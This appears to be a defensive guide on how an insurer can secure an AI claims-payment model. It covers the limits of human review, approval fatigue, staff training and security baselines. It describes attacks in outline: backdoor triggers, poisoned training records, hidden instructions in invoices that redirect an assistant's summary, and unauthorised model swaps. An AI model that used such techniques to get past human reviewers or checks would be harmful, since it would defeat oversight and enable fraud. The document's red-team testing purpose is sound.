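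Trials with language models have since produced similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians who used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

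These studies measure average accuracy, but raising it is not the main reason to have a security reviewer. A handler who overturns a few correct payments but stops one large fraud may lower the average and still be worth employing. Even so, the results are a good reason to choose reviewers who can assess a claim better than the model can. A new employee who has only ever seen claims with the model's answer attached may not be able to do that.

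### What approval rates and code reviews show

Software developers review large volumes of AI output. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests from the company's coding agent. Nearly all of these requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 1% of requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

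Anthropic separately measured how well people review permission requests. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% of those shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

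Auto Mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked only six of the 116 it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than real developers. Those with long sessions may also have differed from the rest, although the decline is consistent with fading attention. Anthropic used the results to justify making Auto Mode the default. The attack Rehberger designed for Auto Mode shows that 89% is not a safe estimate against a skilled attacker.

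People pay less attention to approval requests when they get them often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Frequent requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

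Human review can become less thorough, even when it remains in place, if output grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Developers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague can read before someone merges it into the product. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

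| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |
| Someone merged it | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But developers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years, so the lost review may still have been necessary. The researchers say that their measures miss defects and incidents, and that the results are evidence only against a sudden drop in quality. The falling number of comments is also an imperfect measure of review, because a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to say.

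The same study found no sign that reviewers checked AI-written code less carefully. Allowing for size, people were about as likely to review changes labelled as AI-written as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they left about 9% more comments on the AI-labelled changes. The overall decline therefore probably came from the volume of work.

Other organisations show smaller differences. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate for those with AI involvement was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. Human review did tend to decrease as the evidence of automation increased. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people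 working with AI were closed without explicit review.

### Reviewing the insurer's 1,000 payments

If a handler spends 30 seconds on each of the insurer's 1,000 daily proposals, the work takes 30,000 seconds, or 8.3 hours without a break. That is already more than one full-time job, and half a minute is barely enough to compare the amount with the invoice. In the same 8.3 hours, the handler could spend five minutes on each of 100 proposals. The chance of catching a particular bad payment is:

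chance of catching it = chance that a handler reviews it × chance that the handler then recognises it

Suppose a handler recognises a bad payment 20% of the time after looking at it for 30 seconds, and 70% of the time after five minutes. Suppose also that the 100 largest or most unusual payments include 60% of the bad ones. All three numbers are guesses, although 20% lies between the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked and the third of faulty drafts that the doctors in Biro's study caught.

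| Plan | Handler time per day | Chance of review | Chance of recognition | Chance of catching one bad payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, 30 seconds each | 8.3 hours | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 at random, five minutes each | 8.3 hours | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| The 100 largest or most unusual, five minutes each | 8.3 hours | 60% | 70% | 42% |
| All 1,000, five minutes each | 83 hours | 100% | 70% | 70% |

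Selecting large and unusual payments gives the best result for one handler's day, but this depends heavily on the selection containing 60% of the bad payments. If it contained fewer than about 29%, a quick look at every payment would do better. If the selection rule had no connection with fraud, it would do no better than the random sample. Claims above the insurer's payment ceiling go to a handler anyway, so the rule would have to select payments that are large for the type of repair.

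Reviewing a random sample of payments can show what the selection rule misses, though it is unlikely to catch any particular bad payment. Suppose the handlers also review 20 random payments a day from those the rule passes over, which takes 100 minutes. They would review 7,300 in a year. If one in 1,000 is bad, about seven of those would be bad and the handlers should recognise about five, enough to show the insurer that its rule has a gap.

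Repeated fraud is easier to catch. If ten bad payments each have a 42% chance of detection, and those chances are independent, the chance of catching at least one is over 99% (1 − 0.58¹⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because a handler who accepts one forged invoice is likely to accept a similar one. Once the insurer catches one, it can find the rest by searching its records for the same garage or bank account.

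### Where review has worked

*For the record*, a review of speech software in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Wrong words are often easy to recognise, and someone who was at the appointment knows what the note should say. Omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, compared with the insurer's 30 seconds.

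In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code.

Chanda and colleagues' experiment was also a success overall, since the doctors corrected almost five wrong answers for each right one they abandoned. They had recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, so they had something to compare it with. For its most expensive claims, the insurer could likewise ask the handler to write down an amount before seeing the model's proposal. The study did not test whether this order helps, and working out an amount first would take much longer than approving one already on the screen.

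### What improves review

#### Fewer and clearer requests

Anthropic's users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan comes up less often and describes a whole task, so users may read it more carefully. They may also reject plans because they want a different design, which is unrelated to their ability to spot danger. Stronger evidence would come from an experiment that showed some people a dangerous step as part of a plan and others the same step as a single request.

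Ordinary software can approve or reject many of the requests without human review. A developer doesn't need to approve each command that only reads a file, and a handler doesn't need to check whether a payment is below the limit. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

#### Evidence beside the request

A handler is more likely to notice a $9,000 payment for a $900 repair if the invoice is on the same screen. The screen should show the original invoice, with the total highlighted, and not just the model's summary. Vaccaro and colleagues found that an AI's explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In Chanda and colleagues' study, citations that seemed to support a wrong answer made doctors more likely to accept it.

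An independent warning may help more than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the scores of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

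The trial was small, and because it tested both aids together, it doesn't show which one helped. The insurer could use a similar light, but if the other models make the same mistake as the claims model, a green light might make handlers less careful.

#### Planted test cases

The insurer can put invented bad payments into the queue and count how many its handlers stop. The payment program has to recognise these and discard any that a handler approves. If the handlers stop 30 of 100, their true detection rate is probably between about 21% and 40%. The insurer could then use this measured rate in the payment calculation in place of one of the guesses.

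Planted cases also mean that handlers see bad payments more often, which should help them stay alert. Airports similarly add false images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. There is better evidence that planting works as a measurement than that it improves review of AI output. Anthropic's study used a planted command to measure its testers, but included only one per session and did not examine whether people became more careful afterwards.

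#### A second reviewer

Two people who work separately should catch more errors than one, though the gain may be smaller than managers hope. For each faulty draft in Biro's study, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the problem. The study's figures imply that if two of those doctors, picked at random, had checked every draft and either could have corrected it, they would have caught about 57% of the errors, compared with a third for one doctor.

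The second reviewer has to decide before seeing the first one's answer, because otherwise they may accept it too readily, just as both reviewers might with the model's output. A second reviewer doubles the cost of review, so the insurer could reserve one for decisions that affect many claims, such as changing the shared price list or releasing a newly trained model.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

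Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. For most systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

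Many organisations expected these duties to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not payments for car repairs, so the insurer's claims model may fall outside it. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so an organisation that has to comply will still need its own test, such as planted cases, to measure how much its reviewers catch.

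## Training the staff who use AI systems

Reviewers check only the claims and commands sent to them, but other employees also make choices that affect security, such as which chatbot to paste a letter into or whether to tell anyone that an assistant did something strange. Training can teach a few useful habits, but there appears to be no published trial of whether it protects organisations against AI-specific attacks. The closest comparison is phishing training, and in large trials staff clicked on dangerous links almost as often after training as without it. There is better evidence for making it easy to report anything suspicious.

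### What a course can ask of staff

A course for the insurer's claims handlers could ask four things of them:

- **Keep confidential data out of unapproved tools.** CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) recounts how Samsung engineers pasted the company's source code into ChatGPT for help with debugging, which exposed it to an outside system. A handler who pastes a claimant's medical letter into a personal chatbot account makes the same mistake.
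- **Treat text from outside as untrusted, even after an assistant has summarised it.** If the summary of a garage's letter says that the garage has a new bank account, the handler should confirm this using the contact details on file.
- **Check consequential answers against a source.** Before refusing a claim because the model says the policy excludes flood damage, the handler should read the exclusion.
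- **Report odd behaviour.** Examples include an assistant that opens a file nobody asked for, or one that keeps recommending the same garage.

Handlers can do all of this without knowing how a model works, but somebody has to be ready to receive their reports. CoSAI warns that a vendor's ordinary support desk won't recognise a model's inconsistent output as a security incident. It advises organisations to decide in advance which problems to escalate and to whom. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends a clear way to report concerns, and training for everyone who develops, deploys, uses or maintains an AI system.

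No course can teach staff to spot a backdoor whose trigger they have never seen. A claims handler could use the model for a year and see nothing unusual. When the trigger does appear, the model proposes paying a claim, as it does all day. The handler may still notice that the claim is false, but that takes knowledge of claims rather than of AI. Instructions hidden in tiny white type on an invoice are just as hard to see.

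### Experiments on AI-specific attacks

The closest experiments measure something slightly different from the effect of training. In *Beware EviLLM* (2026), people wrote code with a version of ChatGPT that researchers had manipulated, either through its custom instructions or with a browser plug-in that hijacked copying and pasting. Participants also answered questions about how aware they were of possible errors or malicious content. An experiment like this can show how people behave under attack, but measuring what training adds would also require comparing people who had taken a course with people who had not.

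*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chatted with an AI agent designed to manipulate them. Some of them saw notices in the conversation that pointed out the manipulation. The experiment therefore tested warnings given during the manipulation, whereas staff who take a course have to remember it weeks later without a prompt.

The doctors given altered advice in the Pakistan trial had all taken a course on AI, and the advice still lowered their scores. But the trial had no untrained group to compare them with, so the course may have reduced the damage.

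### What phishing training achieved

Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received one simulated email a month. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error page. In the other four groups, anyone who clicked saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, which was either general or adapted to the email.

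On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The content of the email made a much bigger difference, as four of the ten emails show:

| Subject of the email | Control group that clicked | Trained groups that clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
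| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The small effect is partly due to how little training people received. Only those who clicked saw a training page, and more than half of these sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff completed 24% of the sessions. People who had completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on later emails than those who had not, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful anyway. The trial is therefore strong evidence about training as organisations usually deliver it, but weaker evidence about what people could learn if they paid attention.

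The hospital's compulsory annual course did not appear to help either. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

An earlier ETH Zurich study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found that training increased clicks on simulated phishing emails. It followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a voluntary training page if they fell for a simulated email. This half clicked 3,593 times in total, and the other half 3,087 times. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought that the company's software had protected them from a real attack.

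Short warnings above the suspicious emails worked much better. Employees who saw the warnings clicked 1,427 times, while those who saw none clicked 3,964 times. But the company put these warnings only on its simulated emails, so staff may have learned to associate them with tests.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) ran a second ETH Zurich study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, with 4,554 employees. Training did reduce clicks, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again. The researchers concluded that people benefited from the reminder rather than the lesson, which few read. If the same is true of AI training, the insurer could replace much of a long annual course with brief, regular reminders.

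Training companies report far larger effects. According to Security Today's *Report Reveals Security Training Reduces Global Phishing Click Rates by 86%* (2025), the training company KnowBe4 found that a third of employees fell for simulated attacks before training, and that training cut this rate by 86%. Differences in the difficulty of the emails can distort this before-and-after comparison. At UC San Diego Health, 30.8% of all recipients clicked on the vacation email and 1.8% on the Outlook one, so an organisation that sent the first before a course and the second afterwards would see clicks fall by 94% even if nobody had learned anything. The hospital's annual course used KnowBe4's material and showed no benefit.

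### How far the phishing results carry over

AI-specific attacks resemble phishing because a busy person has to notice a rare danger while doing something else. Lain and colleagues found that even the most easily fooled employees lacked attention more than knowledge. A claims handler with 60 cases left to assess has the same problem. Some AI-specific attacks are even harder to notice than phishing, because a hidden instruction may leave no visible sign to check, such as the sender's address on an email.

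Other decisions about AI are less like phishing. Only a few employees choose which model to download, and they can take their time. The insurer could train them in person and give them a checklist that includes the publisher's exact name and the file format. Ho and colleagues did not test live teaching and accept that it might work better. Staff also don't need to detect an attack to follow a rule against pasting claims into personal chatbots. The phishing trials are a good reason not to rely on staff to recognise attacks, but they are weaker evidence on whether staff can follow simple rules.

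### Reports from staff

People who favour training argue that clicks are the wrong measure. If an attack reaches many employees, one early report can let the organisation stop it before the others respond.

The first ETH Zurich study supports this argument. The company gave about 21,000 employees a button in their email software for reporting suspicious emails. Around 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, probably at least one within five minutes. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months. In the last five months, their reports uncovered 252 large campaigns of real phishing, totalling 28,830 emails.

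Software sorted the reports first, so administrators had a manageable workload of about 1.5 a day to judge. About 68% of the reports were accurate, and employees tended to report more if the company told them when they had been right.

These results show that a reporting button is useful, but they don't show that training makes people use it, and the evidence on that is mixed. DomainTools, a security company, quotes Verizon's 2025 data breach report, in which users with recent training reported about 21% of phishing emails, compared with a base rate of 5%. The comparison doesn't appear to come from a controlled trial, and employers who often train their staff may also encourage reporting in other ways.

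Studies that try to isolate the effect of training found much less. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees and adjusted for differences between the employees. Clicking on one email and seeing the training page raised the chance of reporting the next by about 0.8 percentage points, but it also raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 points. Pages that explicitly urged people to report largely avoided the increase in clicking.

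In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested training on 12,511 employees of a financial technology firm and found no significant effect on how often they clicked or reported phishing emails. In 36% to 55% of the campaigns, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked, but training did not significantly increase that share. The insurer should therefore start by making it easy to report and replying to every report. A course can then explain when to report.

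Staff reports are a better defence against tampering with shared documents and tools, which many people may notice, than against a backdoor aimed at one payment. Suppose someone tampers with the shared price list and 20 handlers get strange answers. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If each has a 21% chance, it rises to 99%. A fraudster using a backdoor may put the trigger phrase in only one claim, so a single handler sees the result and may notice nothing wrong.

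### Unapproved AI tools

Employees often use AI tools in ways their employer can't monitor. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes Verizon's 2026 report, which found that 45% of employees regularly used AI, whether authorised or not, and that 67% of users accessed AI services on work devices through non-corporate accounts. If the 67% refers to these regular users, about 30% of all employees used AI through such accounts. Neither figure measures how many employees shared confidential data.

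Personal accounts also make it harder to investigate a leak. CoSAI reports that Samsung's investigation found employees had exposed code over several sessions, and stresses the need to examine prompt histories. The insurer can keep that history for a corporate account, but it can't see what a handler typed into a personal one.

The insurer could warn staff not to use unapproved tools, or give them an approved tool that does the same job. The approved tool seems more promising because a handler who has to summarise a 40-page letter still needs help after reading a warning. But there appears to be no published trial comparing the two, and some staff may keep using their own chatbot if they find it better. The insurer could test both options by giving the approved tool to half of its teams first, sending the other half a warning, and comparing their traffic to outside AI services. For the most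 sensitive records, it can also restrict copying and block those services.

### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. In its original form, it required providers of AI systems and organisations that use them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The measures had to take account of what staff already knew and the context in which they used the system.

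In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on itself and the member states to encourage such measures. The law that amended the Act in July 2026 grew out of that proposal, but the adopted wording may differ, so organisations should check the current text of Article 4 to see whether the original duty still applies. Neither the original article nor the Commission's proposal sets a compulsory course or a pass mark, so an employer that wants to know whether its training works has to measure that itself.

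### Measuring a course

Completion rates are easy to collect but are weak evidence of security. At UC San Diego Health, an average of 84% of employees were up to date with the annual course, but being up to date made no visible difference to how often they clicked phishing links. Satisfaction surveys have a similar weakness. *TrainShield* (2026) describes a system that gives short lessons when a risky event occurs. Its users rated it above 4 out of 5 on questions about their awareness of risk, but people can feel more aware without behaving differently.

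The insurer can measure behaviour by training a random half of its handlers first and testing everyone before the rest take the course. For example, it could give both halves a harmless invoice with hidden text that makes the assistant's summary ask for a change of bank account. The test should differ from the examples in the course. For each half, the insurer would record:

- the share of handlers who act on the request without confirming it
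- the share who report it
- the time from the first handler opening the invoice to the first report
- the number of false reports about ordinary invoices in the same period.

The time to the first report matters only relative to how fast the attack does harm. A report after 40 minutes is early enough if payments go out at the end of the day, but too late if they go out every ten minutes.

Small organisations will struggle to detect small effects. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. With 20 handlers in each half, the insurer would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 20% to 60%, and would usually miss a much smaller one. It can collect more data by running several different tests before the second half takes the course. Spreading the tests over several months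 would also show whether the benefit lasts. In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite, gains on security quizzes disappeared within one to five months.

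## Checking that the practices are in place and enough together

Even if the insurer has documented access limits, data checks, trained staff and human reviewers, its board still has to find out whether each control works and how many attacks would get past all of them. The official baselines for AI security help with the first task, although most of their provisions cover only whether a control exists. None of the baselines specifies what share of attacks the controls should stop, so the insurer has to measure for itself how many they stop.

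### What the official baselines require

Suppose the insurer has a rule that its server may load only approved models. A written policy and a screenshot of the server's settings show that the control exists. To show that it works, someone has to try to load an unapproved model and record that the server blocked it.

The UK government published its Code of Practice on 31 January 2025. The code is voluntary, so even the provisions marked "shall" apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. Many of these provisions require only that something exists, such as an asset inventory or an audit trail. A few require organisations to check that things work. They must test a system before deploying it, and write and test a recovery plan. If they rely on human oversight to reduce a risk, they must verify the technical measures that support it. This requirement clearly covers the software that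 holds a payment until a handler responds, but it is less clear whether it covers how many bad payments the handler notices. The code only recommends using independent testers.

ETSI, a European standards body, published a specification based on the code in April 2025 and later turned it into a European Standard with nearly identical provisions. It adopted the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard. The insurer can still ignore the standard unless a contract or a regulator requires it. ETSI also has a companion document for auditors on assessing whether a system conforms.

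NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft came out in December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January 2026. In mid-November 2026 the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

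The second project, a set of control overlays, adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as fine-tuning a model that makes predictions. In an annotated outline dated January, NIST (2026) planned to release the first drafts by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June) and finish the series in 2027. On 2 December 2026, the outline was still the newest document on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The page's new name follows a September 2026 executive order that told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

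The overlays may include penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and checks on integrity and provenance. But the outline leaves the assessment of controls to a process it assumes the organisation already has. NIST also says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these baselines that is legally binding. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. According to the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the July 2026 amendments kept the data-poisoning clause.

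Those amendments postponed Article 15 along with Article 14. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates and mentions a grace period for some existing systems. The insurer's claims model may fall outside the high-risk category.

| Baseline | Legal force | Dates | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code of Practice | Voluntary | Published 31 January 2025 | Mostly existence; tests before deployment and of the recovery plan |
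| ETSI standard | Voluntary, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Adopted 8 December 2025; national deadline 30 September 2026 | Nearly the same as the UK code, with a separate guide to assessment |
| NIST profile | Voluntary | Preliminary draft December 2025; no final version by mid-November 2026 | Organised around outcomes, but not final |
| NIST control overlays | Optional suggestions | Outline January 2026; final versions planned for 2027 | Proposed controls include penetration testing |
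| Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Resilience, with no pass mark |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires resistance to attack but doesn't define a test for it. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't require a similar figure for resistance to attack. The guide *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes-or-no compliance checklist. One item is that the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports, which a provider could tick even if the reports showed that the system failed. Nolte's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in the legal article and a gap between its terms and the language of machine-learning research.

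A draft European standard, prEN 18282, may make the duty more precise. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for the draft, says the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a security goal. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives the public comment period as 15 May to 14 July 2026. Until a final version applies, an auditor who reads that a system "complies with Article 15" should ask which tests the provider ran and what the results were.

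### What organisations report doing

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* surveyed about 800 business and security leaders in 92 countries. The share who said their organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the previous year's survey to 64%. The 64% included 40% whose organisations reviewed their tools periodically and 24% whose organisations assessed them only once.

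The increase is large, but the respondents were describing their own organisations and are not a random sample of employers. The Forum produced the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells security services. More importantly, the question was only whether an organisation had a process. It could answer yes if it asks a supplier to fill in a form or if it spends a month attacking the system.

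Surveys of practitioners cover AI-specific attacks more directly. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Those at 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample was small and predates the spread of chatbots, and several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells such tools.

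In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six widely studied kinds of attack. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access or information than they would usually get.

None of these surveys tested a control. Neither did IBM's breach reports, which are a vendor's surveys of organisations that had already suffered a breach. A board can use such figures to see whether its organisation is behind its peers, but not as evidence that its own controls work.

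### How much several checks miss together

Suppose an attack on the insurer has to get past three checks, each of which misses 20% of attacks. If the checks fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If all three checks miss the same attacks, 20% of attacks get through, and the second and third checks add nothing. The share can't be higher, because an attack must get past every check to get through. It could in principle be zero, if no attack got past all three. The board therefore can't work out the combined rate from the three individual rates.

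A simple calculation covers the cases between independence and complete overlap. Let *s* be the share of attacks that defeat every check for the same reason, and assume that the checks fail independently on the rest. Each check then misses a share *m* of the remaining attacks, chosen so that its overall rate stays at 20%:

*m* = (0.2 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

combined share missed = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*³

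| Attacks that defeat all three checks for a shared reason | Combined share missed | Missed out of 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 17 |
| 5% | 5.4% | 54 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 101 |
| 20% | 20% | 200 |

A shared weakness that affects only 1% of attacks doubles the number that get through. If it affects 5%, it accounts for nearly all of the missed attacks. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would only lower the share of attacks that get past every check from about 5.4% to 5.1%, so the money would be better spent on removing the weakness. These figures also assume a fixed mix of attacks, but a fraudster who discovers the shared weakness will use it every time.

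#### One false price list, three checks

Suppose someone plants a false price list in the insurer's document store, with a $900 bumper listed at $1,900. A garage then submits an invoice for $1,900. The model compares the invoice with the list and proposes payment. A program compares the proposed payment with the same list and finds no problem. The handler reads in the model's summary that the invoice matches the approved price, and approves the payment.

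On paper, the payment passed three checks, but each depended on the same document. The insurer can look for this kind of problem by listing what each check relies on:

| Check | Price list | Model's summary | Original invoice | Past payments for the same part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Price program | Yes | No | No | No |
| Handler, as things stand | Yes, through the summary | Yes | No | No |
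| Handler, after a change | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Anything that appears in several rows is a possible shared cause of failure. The list should also cover people and accounts, because an administrator who can edit the price list and switch off the program could defeat both checks. The insurer could show the handler the original invoice and what it paid for the same bumper last year. The $2,000 payment ceiling doesn't depend on the price list. It would let this invoice through but would limit the loss if the false price were $9,000.

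The insurer can measure the overlap by sending the same 200 test attacks through all three checks. Each attack has to go through every check, even if an earlier one catches it, so that staff can see whether the later ones would have caught it too. If each check misses 40 attacks and the failures are independent, about 1.6 attacks should get past all three. If 12 get past, the combined miss rate is 6%, and staff should find out what those 12 have in common.

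### Testing the insurer's controls

Someone outside the team that runs a control should test it, with written permission and a list of every test item they plant. The number of trials needed depends on the control. A hash check should catch every altered record, so one miss shows it is broken. A filter or a human reviewer has a detection rate, which takes many trials to estimate. If a filter catches 16 of 20 test items, its true rate could be from about 56% to 94%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

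#### Marked records in the training data

The tester writes 100 harmless claims that contain an invented phrase and end in full payment. The tester adds some directly to the protected files after the insurer has hashed those files, enters others through the normal editing screen under an employee's login, and submits the rest as new claims. The team then prepares the data for training as usual.

The hash check should catch all the records that the tester added directly. Filters, the change log and people who read samples are meant to catch the others, so the tester counts how many each finds. The insurer should be concerned if any direct change gets past the hash check, if nobody questions the changes made through the editing screen, or if the filters catch fewer records than the insurer assumed. It should also be concerned if the team finds a marked record but can't trace how it got there.

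The tester has to remove every remaining marked record before the real training run. In a stricter version, the insurer trains a disposable copy of the model on the marked data and sees whether its usual checks detect that the phrase leads to full payment.

#### An unauthorised model swap

Working on a replica of the live server, the tester logs in as an ordinary developer and tries to replace the claims model with three other files:

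- a copy with one weight changed and no new signature
- a copy with a valid signature from the wrong publisher
- an old version that the insurer itself signed but has since withdrawn.

The old version is the easiest to overlook. Its signature is genuine and nobody has altered the file, so a signature check alone will accept it. The server also needs a list of the versions it may currently load.

If the server loads any of the three files, the control has failed. The insurer should also be concerned if the server rejects them but nobody receives an alert, because an attacker could then keep trying. The tester should record how far one person got without a colleague's approval.

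#### A timed rollback

The UK government's code recommends that organisations make sure they can restore a "known good state". To test this, a tester announces that a document or model has been poisoned and times how long the organisation takes to restore a system that gives the right answers on a fixed set of test claims. That time includes working out which version came before the tampering, which may take longer than copying the files.

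The team has to restore everything that shapes the model's answers, including the system prompt, the configuration and the document store. If it restores only the weights, the poisoned document will still be there.

If the insurer makes its 1,000 daily proposals over ten hours and the rollback takes six, about 600 claims would have to wait or go to handlers. Handlers would need 50 hours to assess all of them at five minutes each. The insurer should decide beforehand how large a backlog it can tolerate, and be concerned if the rollback takes long enough to exceed it. It has a more serious problem if the restored files don't match their stored hashes, or if nobody can tell which version was clean.

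#### Known-bad proposals for reviewers

The insurer can estimate how well the checks work together by reusing the invented bad payments it plants to test its handlers. It should use only those that have got past the model and the price program, because handlers don't see the others in real use. Payments that get past both are likely to be harder to spot.

If handlers stop 30 of 100 bad payments rather than the 80 the insurer assumed, they miss 70%. Even if the other two checks each miss 20% and all the failures are independent, the share of bad payments that gets past all three checks rises from 0.8% to 2.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7). The insurer should also be concerned if handlers catch far fewer bad payments late in the day, or if they reject a payment and the money leaves anyway.

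#### When to test again

Test results go out of date when the system changes. When ETSI (2026) launched a method for continuous assessment, it argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. ETSI's baseline standard and the UK code both recommend a new round of security tests after any major update.

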